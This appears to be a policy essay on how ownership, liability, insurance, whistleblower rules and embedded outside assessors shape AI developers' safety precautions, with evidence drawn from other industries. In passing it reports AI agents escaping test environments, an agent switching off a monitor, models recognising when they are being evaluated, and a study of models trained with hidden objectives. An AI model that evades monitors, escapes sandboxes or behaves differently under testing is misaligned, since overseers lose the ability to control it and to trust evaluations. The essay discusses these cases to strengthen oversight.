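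Two developers can probably warn each other that agents have found a way out of a test environment they both use. They take a much larger legal risk if they agree to stop training until both have fixed the flaw. A statute requiring the pause would remove most of that risk, because companies that obey the same legal duty aren't conspiring. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

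Until then, the main national arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A signatory that fears being overtaken can presumably set the accord aside without breaking any law.

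### A customer that punished a refusal

Customers, including the US government, can also press a developer to loosen its safety limits. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would not accept restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, while nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist.

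Courts have ruled differently on two designations that the government made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A federal appeals court upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

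The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This could cause trouble for safety duties in general, because being able to monitor, restrict or switch off a model helps a developer prevent harm but could now count against it when it sells to the government.

Anthropic's limits were its own policy, so the Pentagon could look for a supplier without them. A statute that barred every developer from selling AI for those two purposes would have closed off that option. The race model applies here to customers as well as rivals, since a developer can keep a limit more easily when no other developer is allowed to drop it. But Congress would have to pass such a law against the wishes of the executive branch, which would also have to enforce it. The dispute also shows a risk of public ownership, since a government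 laboratory would have been less able to refuse the same request.

### Less competition or less concentration

The two camps both want to change the market, but their proposals can conflict. Binding rivals to a common pace would reduce competition, at least over speed, while breaking up powerful companies would reduce concentration and could add competitors to the race. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* argues that the public shouldn't have to choose between competition and safety. That is true of competition over price or privacy, but harder to defend for competition to build the most capable model first.

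A concentrated industry is easier to coordinate and inspect. Four executives endorsed the same plan in one day, and a regulator could station evaluators at six companies far more easily than at sixty. A merger between two of the six would leave one fewer competing developer to inspect. OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival, which would deliberately reduce the number of competitors in a similar way.

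But the merged company would also be harder to punish. It would employ more of the experts whom regulators need, and a government that relied on its models could not easily order it to stop. With only one or two developers left, a mistake at either would matter more, and no rival could show that a safer method worked. Brennan and colleagues worry about this kind of power. The race model does not address it because, under its assumptions, the winner's politics don't matter once its AI is safe.

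Some measures avoid the trade-off. Separating cloud companies from developers would reduce Google's power without adding a competitor, since Google DeepMind already exists. A statutory waiting period for new models would slow every leading developer without a merger or private pact, and the companies could still compete on price and reliability. It also wouldn't change who owns them, so supporters of uniform safety duties could accept it as readily as critics of the market. But a developer could break the rule by using a new model for research inside the company, where customers wouldn't see it, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on whether inspectors could detect this.

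## Whether rules can reach the precautions that matter

Some safety duties are even harder to check than a waiting period for new models. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a safety framework, but perhaps only a few of its staff know whether testers searched hard for dangers or stopped once the results were good enough to launch.

A verifiable precaution is a safety measure whose presence or absence a regulator or court can establish. If most of the precautions that prevent serious harm are verifiable, lawmakers can require them of every developer, whoever owns it. Otherwise, safety depends more on what the people in control want. Economists worked out much of this reasoning in the 1980s and 1990s, in work on prisons, schools and power stations.

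### When ownership makes no difference

In 1987 David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz described conditions under which a government would get the same result from a private firm as from an ideal public one. The government auctions the right to produce something and promises to pay the winner whatever the output is worth to society. The winner then profits by doing what the government wants, and competition between bidders returns the expected profit to the public. This works only if the government can measure what the output is worth and the bidders are equally well informed and indifferent to risk.

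The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that charged each developer for all the harm its models are expected to do to other people. A greedy owner would then take the same precautions as a kind one. No regulator can do this, because nobody can measure expected harm accurately enough.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked what happens when a contract has gaps. Their main example is a prison. A government can specify how many meals the prisoners get, but it can't foresee every situation the guards will face. The manager may save money, for example by hiring cheaper guards, in ways that make the prison worse without breaking the contract. The government may notice the decline and still be unable to prove it to a court.

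In a model of prison contracting, whoever owns the prison decides anything the contract doesn't specify. A private owner keeps the savings from a cost cut and bears none of the damage. If e is the effort put into cutting costs, c(e) the money saved and b(e) the damage to quality, the best level of effort for society is where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, the point where one more unit of effort gains only as much as it costs. The private owner ignores b and continues until c′(e) = 1, which cuts costs too much. A public manager needs the government's permission for each cut, so the damage is taken into account, but the manager gets little reward for good ideas and has too few of them. In the model, public ownership is better when cost cuts do almost as much damage as they save and there is little room for improvement. Private ownership is better for collecting rubbish, where a cost cut does little damage,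 and for making weapons, because the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract.

Hart and colleagues remark in a footnote that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, and an AI safety statute fits that description. They compare governments with private contractors, so their work doesn't establish that a nonprofit's laboratory would be safer than Google's. But as in their analysis, the people in control decide whatever the statute leaves open. Competition could discipline them if customers could judge quality and go elsewhere, but most of the people a dangerous model might hurt are not its customers.

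A statute with gaps may look something like American prison standards, which typically require a prison to have written rules on a subject but usually leave their content to the prison. California, New York and Illinois do much the same when they require AI developers to have a safety framework.

### A safety test that costs $200 million

A simple inequality helps to show where ownership comes in. A developer takes a precaution if

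B + wE + F ≥ C

B is the expected loss the developer itself avoids by taking the precaution (in the earlier negligence formula, B was the burden). E is the expected harm other people avoid, and w is the weight the developer's controllers give that harm, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as their own losses). F is the expected penalty for skipping the precaution, and C is the precaution's cost.

Suppose a test costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls by $500 million, so the test is well worth running. But the developer could pay only $10 billion before it went bankrupt. Its own share of the benefit, B, is therefore 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, and the other $400 million is E. These figures are invented, but they give the following results:

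| Situation | B + wE + F | C | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers care only about money (w = 0); no penalty | $100 million | $200 million | No |
| Controllers give others' harm a quarter of full weight (w = 0.25); no penalty | $200 million | $200 million | Yes, just |
| w = 0; $200 million fine with even odds of detection | $200 million | $200 million | Yes, just |
| Delay also loses $400 million of sales to rivals; w = 1; no penalty | $500 million | $600 million | No |
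| Every rival has to test too, so no sales are lost; w = 0; no penalty | $100 million | $200 million | No |

Each of the three positions in this debate would change a different term. Uniform duties raise F, writing a mission into the corporate form is meant to raise w, and binding rivals to a common rule lowers C. In the example, a modest increase in either F or w is enough as long as the developer doesn't lose its customers because of the test.

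When testing would lose a developer sales to a rival, even controllers who value strangers' losses as highly as their own skip the test. This is a mistake from society's point of view, because most of those sales would go to the rival rather than disappear. A rule that every rival obeys removes that loss. A purely selfish developer would still lose a net $100 million by testing, so somebody has to punish it for skipping the test, or its controllers have to care a little about strangers' losses. Without the common rule, the selfish developer would run the test only if it faced an expected penalty of $500 million, which at even odds of detection means a $1 billion fine. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

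Well-intentioned directors also need accurate information. If they wrongly believe that the test cuts the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, they will estimate its total benefit at $50 million and skip it even with w = 1. A developer that hasn't searched for a danger is likely to underestimate it.

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) derives a test of the same form. In its model, a founder chooses between a clean business and a dirtier, more profitable one. The founder chooses the clean one only if the weight given to social harm exceeds the extra profit from the dirty business divided by the damage it does. Skipping the safety test earns the developer a net $100 million and does $400 million of expected damage to others, so the threshold is again 0.25.

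Hart and Zingales were answering Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that companies should make money within the rules and leave good causes to individuals and governments. They agree with him when profit and harm are separable, as with corporate gifts to charity, because shareholders can take the profit and give the money away themselves. They disagree when nobody outside the company can undo the harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. In their example, Walmart may do more good by not selling high-capacity gun magazines than its shareholders could do by spending the profits from those sales on gun control.

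Some of the harm from AI is separable in this sense. If a developer's data centres cause pollution, its shareholders could perhaps pay someone else to pollute less. But they can't use their dividends to undo a break-in by an AI agent into a hospital's computers. For harms like that, either the law has to make the developer consider other people before launch, or the people who control the developer have to do so themselves.

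Hart and Zingales doubt that the law can always achieve social goals, because some, such as treating workers with dignity, are very hard to write into a regulation. They propose letting shareholders vote on company policy. That would change little at Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, because the founders can outvote everyone else on most questions.

### Developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause

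If the developer in the example could pay the full $50 billion, B would be $500 million and the developer would run the test out of self-interest. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how a lack of money weakens liability. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 the same as one that costs $30,000, because they lose everything either way. Such people take too little care, and they take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

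An owner's wealth can therefore affect a developer's precautions even if the owner cares about no one else. Suppose a company with $100 billion bought the developer, and the victims of a disaster could claim against the buyer. The developer would run the test even if its new owner cared less about strangers than the old one had. Courts usually protect a parent company from its subsidiary's debts, though. Removing that protection is one of the remedies Shavell considers, and it works to the extent that the parent has money at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. Lawmakers could make this change without restricting who may own a developer.

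Anthropic has more than $200 billion in cash after its listing, so it could pay for a $50 billion disaster. The richest developers would be unable to pay only for larger catastrophes, but a small laboratory with a dangerous model would be unable to pay for much smaller ones.

A developer's incentive to take precautions also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, a developer that runs the test has taken reasonable care and isn't liable. In the example, skipping the test would then expose the developer to a 2% chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $200 million, which equals the cost of the test. Shavell found more generally that negligence gives injurers with limited assets a stronger incentive to be careful than strict liability does. But this advantage disappears if the court can't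 tell whether the injurer was careful.

The same limit applies to fines. A developer with $10 billion can't face an expected penalty larger than $10 billion multiplied by its chance of being caught. If that chance is below 1%, no fine, however large, will supply the missing $100 million. The chance is probably much higher when a developer skips a specific test due on a set date. It could easily be below 1% when staff run a test half-heartedly, because a regulator would have to hear about the lack of effort and then prove it. Prison sentences for managers would not be limited by the developer's assets, but they would need stronger proof.

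### Effort moves to whatever the law measures

Strict enforcement of verifiable duties can even make the other precautions worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Teachers who are paid by their pupils' scores in basic skills may teach less of what the exam leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time because the builder would save time on the parts of the job that the owner can't judge. When the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract in their model pays a fixed wage with no bonus.

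Suppose a developer has 30 people working on safety, and a new law fines it for late or incomplete reports. Its managers might move ten of those people to writing reports. The reports would improve, but a third fewer people would be looking for dangers nobody had thought of. In the inequality, a higher F for reports raises C for searching, because the same scarce engineers do both jobs.

Rewarding a measured task doesn't always draw effort away from unmeasured ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that such rewards are more attractive when doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. Incident reports may have this effect, since a team that has to explain how one agent escaped will know better where to look for the next escape. Testers probably learn less from a framework written mainly by lawyers.

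Two remedies also follow from the model. One is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer could have a compliance office write its reports and have people on fixed pay, with no launch targets, search for dangers. The other is to weaken the rewards for competing activities. At an AI company, the strongest such reward is usually shares. Their value rises when products sell but seldom when a tester finds nothing. To act on this, a lawmaker would have to regulate how a developer pays its safety staff. That would interfere slightly with the developer's commercial structure, but far less than changing who controls the company.

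### Which AI precautions an outsider can check

| Precaution | What a regulator can usually establish | What would let it establish more |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Whether it exists and when it changed | Very little is needed |
| Reporting incidents | Whether the developer reported a known incident on time | Access to internal records; protected staff |
| Running a named test | Whether the test took place and what it found | Outsiders who repeat the test |
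| Searching hard for danger | Very little | Outsiders who do their own search; planted faults |
| Stopping on ambiguous evidence | Whether work stopped, but seldom whether it should have | Stopping rules agreed in advance |

A duty to report incidents is easy to enforce once somebody outside the company knows that an incident has happened. Hugging Face knew because it was the victim. But outsiders might not learn about an agent that switched off a monitor inside the company, and the developer can't report an escape it failed to notice, so the duty depends on how well the developer monitors its agents.

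If the law names a test, running it leaves records, so a developer that never ran it will have trouble pretending that it did. The result is harder to trust. Engineers can run the test with poor tools or too little time, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. In March 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated in 33% of its runs on one version of a test. Apollo's researchers warned that this makes evaluations less trustworthy, according to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test*. The problem has grown since. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A developer could therefore complete every test the law required and still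 know little about how its model behaves outside them.

Searching hard means going beyond the named tests by trying unusual attacks, following up odd results and giving the model the best available tools to see what it can do. After a month, a team that did this and a team that made little effort may both report that they found nothing. A law can require a certain number of staff or hours, but a developer can meet that requirement with people who have little interest in the work.

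A regulator could test how well developers search their models for faults by planting some and publishing how many each developer's team caught. Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Such tests would turn part of a vague duty into a score, though the teams might become good at finding planted faults and little else, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect.

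### Assessors inside the companies

The more general remedy is to let outsiders see what the staff see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had been moving toward this before anyone gave it an office. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions leading to a later catastrophe. The reviewers read an unredacted draft of Anthropic's report and asked for more evidence, in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions.

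For a later review of the risk that AI automates research and development, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of its report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The reviewers expected the company to change its public report along the lines they had discussed (METR, 2026). These reviews are good evidence that a well-informed outsider can get a developer to correct its account of a risk. Correcting a launch decision is harder, partly because of timing. METR posted this review in May, and the report was from February.

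AI companies with different ownership structures have accepted similar outside scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust; OpenAI, a company under a nonprofit; and Google and Meta, two advertising companies. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. But all four had volunteered, and xAI was not among them.

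On 15 October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture remain off limits. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without approval. Anthropic can require it to redact information in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported.

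Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a system with three levels. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is at the lowest level, where it does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission, and only METR has reached the highest level.

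Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and need enough expertise to recognise how an evaluation can go wrong. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic works separately from the METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects. These terms address the main weakness of an auditor that a company picks and pays, the arrangement Illinois will require from 2028. Auditors in Illinois will have statutory backing, however, while METR can work at Anthropic only with the company's consent.

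OpenAI announced its own scheme in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Such a delay matters because a warning published after a launch can't prevent the launch.

Six people may not be enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks, which Anthropic itself uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their capacity keeping up with what they are given, and he calls the arrangement a pilot. He seems right about coverage, but an incomplete search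 can still be a useful check. If the assessors repeat one in ten of the company's investigations and keep finding things that its testers missed, they have good evidence that the testers aren't trying hard enough.

Being on site doesn't guarantee access to information either. In the 1990s the company ESMOR ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey with government officials on the premises. According to the official report that Hart and colleagues cite, ESMOR told its guards not to share information with the officials and encouraged the government to reassign one who had complained. The government also failed to enforce contract terms that ESMOR openly violated. A riot broke out in June 1995. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with assessors, but it could change its mind when the findings start to cost it money. A statute could remove that choice by making access compulsory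 and protecting employees who talk to assessors, as Dario Amodei's outline for legislation would partly do.

None of the announced terms lets METR hold back a launch. Lawmakers could give an independent assessor that power by requiring its signed opinion that the search for dangers was adequate before a model is released. A court would only have to check whether the developer had the opinion in time, not judge the search itself. A thorough search would then be a largely verifiable precaution, whoever owned the developer. But the law would depend heavily on a few assessors, who could be wrong, overworked or too friendly with the developer staff they see every day.

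### Insurers and employees

Compulsory insurance could make a poor developer behave like a rich one. In the example, a fair premium for full cover against the $50 billion disaster is $1 billion without the test and $500 million with it. Spending $200 million on the test would save the developer $500 million in premiums, so it would test even if its controllers cared only about money.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer ran the test properly. Otherwise it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer has less reason to test than it had without insurance, because its own $10 billion is no longer at risk. Shavell proved in his model that compulsory full cover leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe it and to none if they can't. An insurer might find it easier than a regulator to check the testing, since it has its own money to lose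 and can refuse cover to a developer that keeps its assessors out.

Developers are unlikely to buy this much cover voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses above $10 billion, which the developer would not bear even without insurance. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to help them tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk. The largest losses may be more than the whole insurance industry can cover, according to Anthropic's prospectus, so compulsory cover looks more promising for accidents that cost millions or low billions of dollars.

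Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might do. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that such rules can keep out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. A $50 billion minimum would exclude a careful laboratory with $10 billion and admit a careless one with $60 billion.

Employees already have the information that insurers and regulators lack. If whistleblower protection raised the chance of detecting a half-hearted search from 1% to 10%, the fine needed to deter the selfish developer would fall from $10 billion, which is everything it has, to $1 billion. Such protection may be the cheapest improvement available, and it works no matter who owns the developer.

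Current whistleblower protections don't fit the problem very well. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public. A tester who thinks the team stopped looking for dangers too soon may have no specific danger to report because the testing ended early. A better rule would also protect truthful statements to regulators and assessors about how the testing was done. Even under that rule, the tester's shares might lose value if people took the report seriously.

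### Deciding to stop when the evidence is unclear

In June, OpenAI staff had evidence of the agents' suspicious activity but wrongly saw no need to stop it. An assessor working alongside them might have made the same mistake.

Rules can replace some of these judgements. A developer could agree in advance to halt an evaluation whenever an agent contacts an outside machine without permission, and to resume only when an assessor consents. It is then easy to verify from the logs whether the developer halted. Such a rule will also stop a lot of harmless work. If 19 alarms in 20 are false and each halt costs $10 million, the developer spends $200 million for every real danger it catches. That is cheap if the danger is large, but after 19 false alarms, engineers will want to loosen the rule.

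A stopping rule can only cover signs that somebody anticipated. New models keep behaving in unfamiliar ways, so there will be cases where no rule applies and the evidence supports either stopping or continuing. The developer is then free to decide, like the prison owner in Hart and colleagues' model, who decides whatever the contract leaves open. A fine won't help much, since a court would have to find that stopping was plainly right when informed people disagreed at the time. In these cases, what matters most is the weight w, who has the power to decide, and how much they stand to lose by waiting.

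Lawmakers could also give that decision to a public official. The official would need to be reachable within hours, understand the model about as well as the engineers do, and be willing to take the blame for halting work that turned out to be safe.

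## What ownership and profit pressure did to safety in other industries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has this kind of authority. It stations inspectors at every American nuclear plant and can shut down a plant it considers unsafe. Around 2000, about half of the country's plants passed to owners with more to gain from higher profits, while the commission and its rules stayed in place. Economists have used changes like this to test whether a business becomes less safe when its owner or finances change but the law does not.

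### Nuclear plants sold to profit-seeking operators

American nuclear plants used to belong to utilities, and states set the utilities' prices high enough to cover their costs. When states deregulated electricity in the late 1990s and early 2000s, many utilities sold their plants to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices. Critics expected the new owners to spend less on safety.

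Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared nuclear plants that utilities sold with plants they kept, before and after the sales. Changes that affected the whole industry, such as a new federal rule, would affect both groups and cancel out. Unplanned power changes, which indicate a malfunction, fell at the sold plants relative to the others, as did fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure. Output at the sold plants rose by 10 percentage points after the sales, or more than 40 billion kilowatt hours a year in total, so the safety gains did not come from running the plants less.

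A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. Hausman (2014) suggested on a London School of Economics blog that independent owners improved maintenance because they bore that loss themselves. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices had less reason to worry about stoppages.

The improvement may not be real, however. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side found that the sales made the plants less safe, which matters more to anyone who wants the same rules for every owner.

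But Hausman's explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, since otherwise a safety problem might cost the owner little. Hausman also warned that an owner might skip repairs at a plant that was about to close.

### Deaths in nursing homes bought by private equity

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit a few years later. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened to patients when these firms bought American nursing homes. The data, from 2000 to 2017, covered about 12,400 homes and 4.2 million patients whose short stays were paid for by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Private equity firms acquired 1,674 of the homes. All the homes were run for profit, so the study compares one kind of profit-seeking owner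 with another.

In a simple before-and-after comparison, the share of patients who died during their stay or within 90 days of leaving rose by 0.3 percentage points after a buyout, about 2% of the average. But the nursing homes also admitted healthier patients after a buyout, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the distance between patients' homes and the nursing homes. Patients typically go to a nursing home within about five miles, and how near they live to one owned by private equity has little to do with how ill they are. Comparing patients by distance is therefore a little like assigning them to nursing homes at random.

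By this method, going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised the death rate by 11% of the average. If 0.3 percentage points is about 2% of the average, then the average is about 15%, and the increase is one or two more deaths per hundred patients. The homes cut the hours of nursing assistants, who provide most of the everyday care, by 3%. They employed more registered nurses, and high-risk patients seem to have done no worse. The additional deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients, who depend more on help with moving, washing and eating.

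The main weakness is that private equity firms chose which homes to buy. They preferred larger homes in cities, and Gupta and colleagues can't rule out that other homes would benefit from a buyout. The supporting evidence is also less consistent than the headline figure. Pressure ulcers rose by 8.5% in the simple comparison but did not rise in the one based on distance. Still, deaths did not start rising before the buyouts. The result also held for large chains whose size had not changed, so chain growth is unlikely to explain it.

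Most later research has found that private equity made nursing homes worse. *Care or Profit?* (Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies and found links between private equity ownership and more breaches of care standards, more hospital admissions and more deaths, although some aspects of care improved. *Nursing home finances associated with real estate investment trust and private equity* found that spending on wages per resident fell by 8% after private equity invested but rose by 3% after real estate investment trusts did, so outside investors don't always cut spending on staff.

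Hospitals show a similar pattern in emergency care. Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* describes a study comparing 49 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 293 similar ones. In the emergency departments of the acquired hospitals, deaths among Medicare patients rose by seven per 10,000 visits, or 13%, and spending on salaries fell by 18%. The researchers think the staffing cuts likely caused the increase in deaths.

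Other takeovers in health care have been harmless or even helpful. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* found no significant change in preventable hospital admissions after private equity firms bought American primary care practices. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* found that after German hospitals changed owners, the death rate within a month of a heart attack fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 12.8%. The acquired hospitals also became more likely to have a laboratory for treating blocked heart arteries. A new owner can add equipment as well as make cuts, and the effect on patients depends on which matters more for their care.

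### Injuries at companies that answer to the stock market

Private equity looks much better in a study of workplace accidents. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) covers American companies that private equity firms took off the stock market between 1997 and 2007. It compares injuries at each workplace in the four years before and after the buyout with injuries at up to five workplaces of similar size in the same industry.

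The injury rate fell by 11% to 15%, or 0.74 to 1.00 injuries a year per hundred workers. At a workplace of average size, with 448 employees, that meant three or four fewer injuries a year. The fall began in the second year, which makes sense if new owners need time to change how people work.

Companies report their own injuries, so the new owners might have hidden more of them. Cohn and colleagues therefore looked at surprise inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Before the buyouts, inspectors found a serious violation in about a third of their visits. Afterwards that share fell by 22–29% compared with similar workplaces. This is good evidence that the workplaces became safer.

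Why listed companies became safer after buyouts is less clear. Injuries did not fall after buyouts of companies that were already private, though that sample was small. They fell most at companies that many stock analysts had followed and whose shareholders traded often. One explanation is that leaving the stock market freed managers from worrying about the next quarter's earnings. A former private equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that owners sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years, and that listed companies don't have that freedom. But these companies differed from the others in many other ways, and Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative.

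Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel looked for the same pressure in listed companies. A company's share price can fall sharply if its earnings miss analysts' forecasts by even a cent, so companies that just reach the forecast are more likely than others to have made a special effort to do so. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, Caskey and Ozel matched injury reports from 2002 to 2011 with the finances of 868 companies and picked out those that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents.

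At the typical workplace in that group, one worker in 24 had a reported injury, compared with one in 27 elsewhere. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) puts the gap at roughly 12% after adjusting for other differences. Injuries were higher where these companies had cut optional spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each worker produced more.

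The study can't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries, because a company that barely meets its targets may be badly run in other ways. It also left out regulated companies because outsiders already oversee their operations. Its evidence therefore comes from firms that are rarely inspected, and a closely supervised industry might behave differently.

The gap was smaller where injuries were more expensive for the company, such as where unions were strong or premiums for workers' compensation insurance were high. It was also smaller at companies with many government contracts, because governments often refuse to hire firms with poor safety records. An AI developer can't count on its government customers to favour safety in the same way, since the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its models.

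Analyst coverage may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies with more analysts following them had fewer injuries and discussed safety more on calls with investors. Scrutiny may therefore make companies more careful in general, even if they become less careful when they are about to miss a forecast. Managers' visits seem to have a similar effect. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which workplaces that headquarters could easily reach had fewer violations, but had more when managers were struggling to meet earnings forecasts.

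State ownership doesn't necessarily remove profit pressure either. The same article describes a study in which state-owned companies in China released more toxic gas when under pressure to deliver earnings.

This matters more for Anthropic now that it is listed, because analysts will publish forecasts of its earnings. Its founders can't lose a shareholder vote over a delayed model, but its employees' wealth depends on the share price. Studies of factory injuries don't show how large the effect on AI safety would be, but they make it hard to assume there would be none.

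### Airlines with thin profits

Rich and poor companies can both want profit, but a poor one may be unable to pay for safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined whether American airlines had more accidents after less profitable years, using data on 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose estimated each airline's accident rate per flight from its profit margin in the previous year, adjusting for factors such as flight length, the airline's experience and general improvements in aircraft. Using the previous year's profits mattered because an accident can itself reduce profits.

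Airlines with lower profits had more accidents, and the link was clearest among small and medium-sized airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated all of them, but that did not remove the effect of profits. Rose expected airlines to weigh the cost of complying against the chance of being caught and the penalty, much as the developer would when deciding whether to run a $200 million test.

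Accidents are too rare to conclude much more than this. The average airline in Rose's data had a fatal accident about once every six years, so most of the analysis combined fatal and non-fatal accidents. Combining them works if the same failings cause both. Low profits might also be a sign of bad management, which could cause accidents too.

Later studies disagree about airlines. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its financial target, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). The risk fell as airlines moved further above or below the target. This resembles Caskey and Ozel's finding about earnings forecasts. A manager just short of a target has the most to gain from a small saving. Madsen suggested that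 regulators concentrate on airlines near their targets. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* notes that earlier research had reached contradictory conclusions, perhaps because researchers looked for a straight-line relationship between profitability and accidents.

A regulator of AI developers could apply the same idea with little extra effort by examining launches most closely when they come in the last weeks of a quarter or just before a share sale, whoever owns the company.

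### The Boeing 737 MAX

Commercial pressure can also affect inspection. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if such training was necessary, which gave Boeing's managers a reason to play down how much the plane had changed.

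The FAA has to certify new aircraft, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees, who are supposed to act on the agency's behalf. After an investigation, a US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, its customers and pilots. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the employees doing this work reported undue pressure.

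In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed after MCAS responded to false sensor readings by forcing the plane's nose down. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people.

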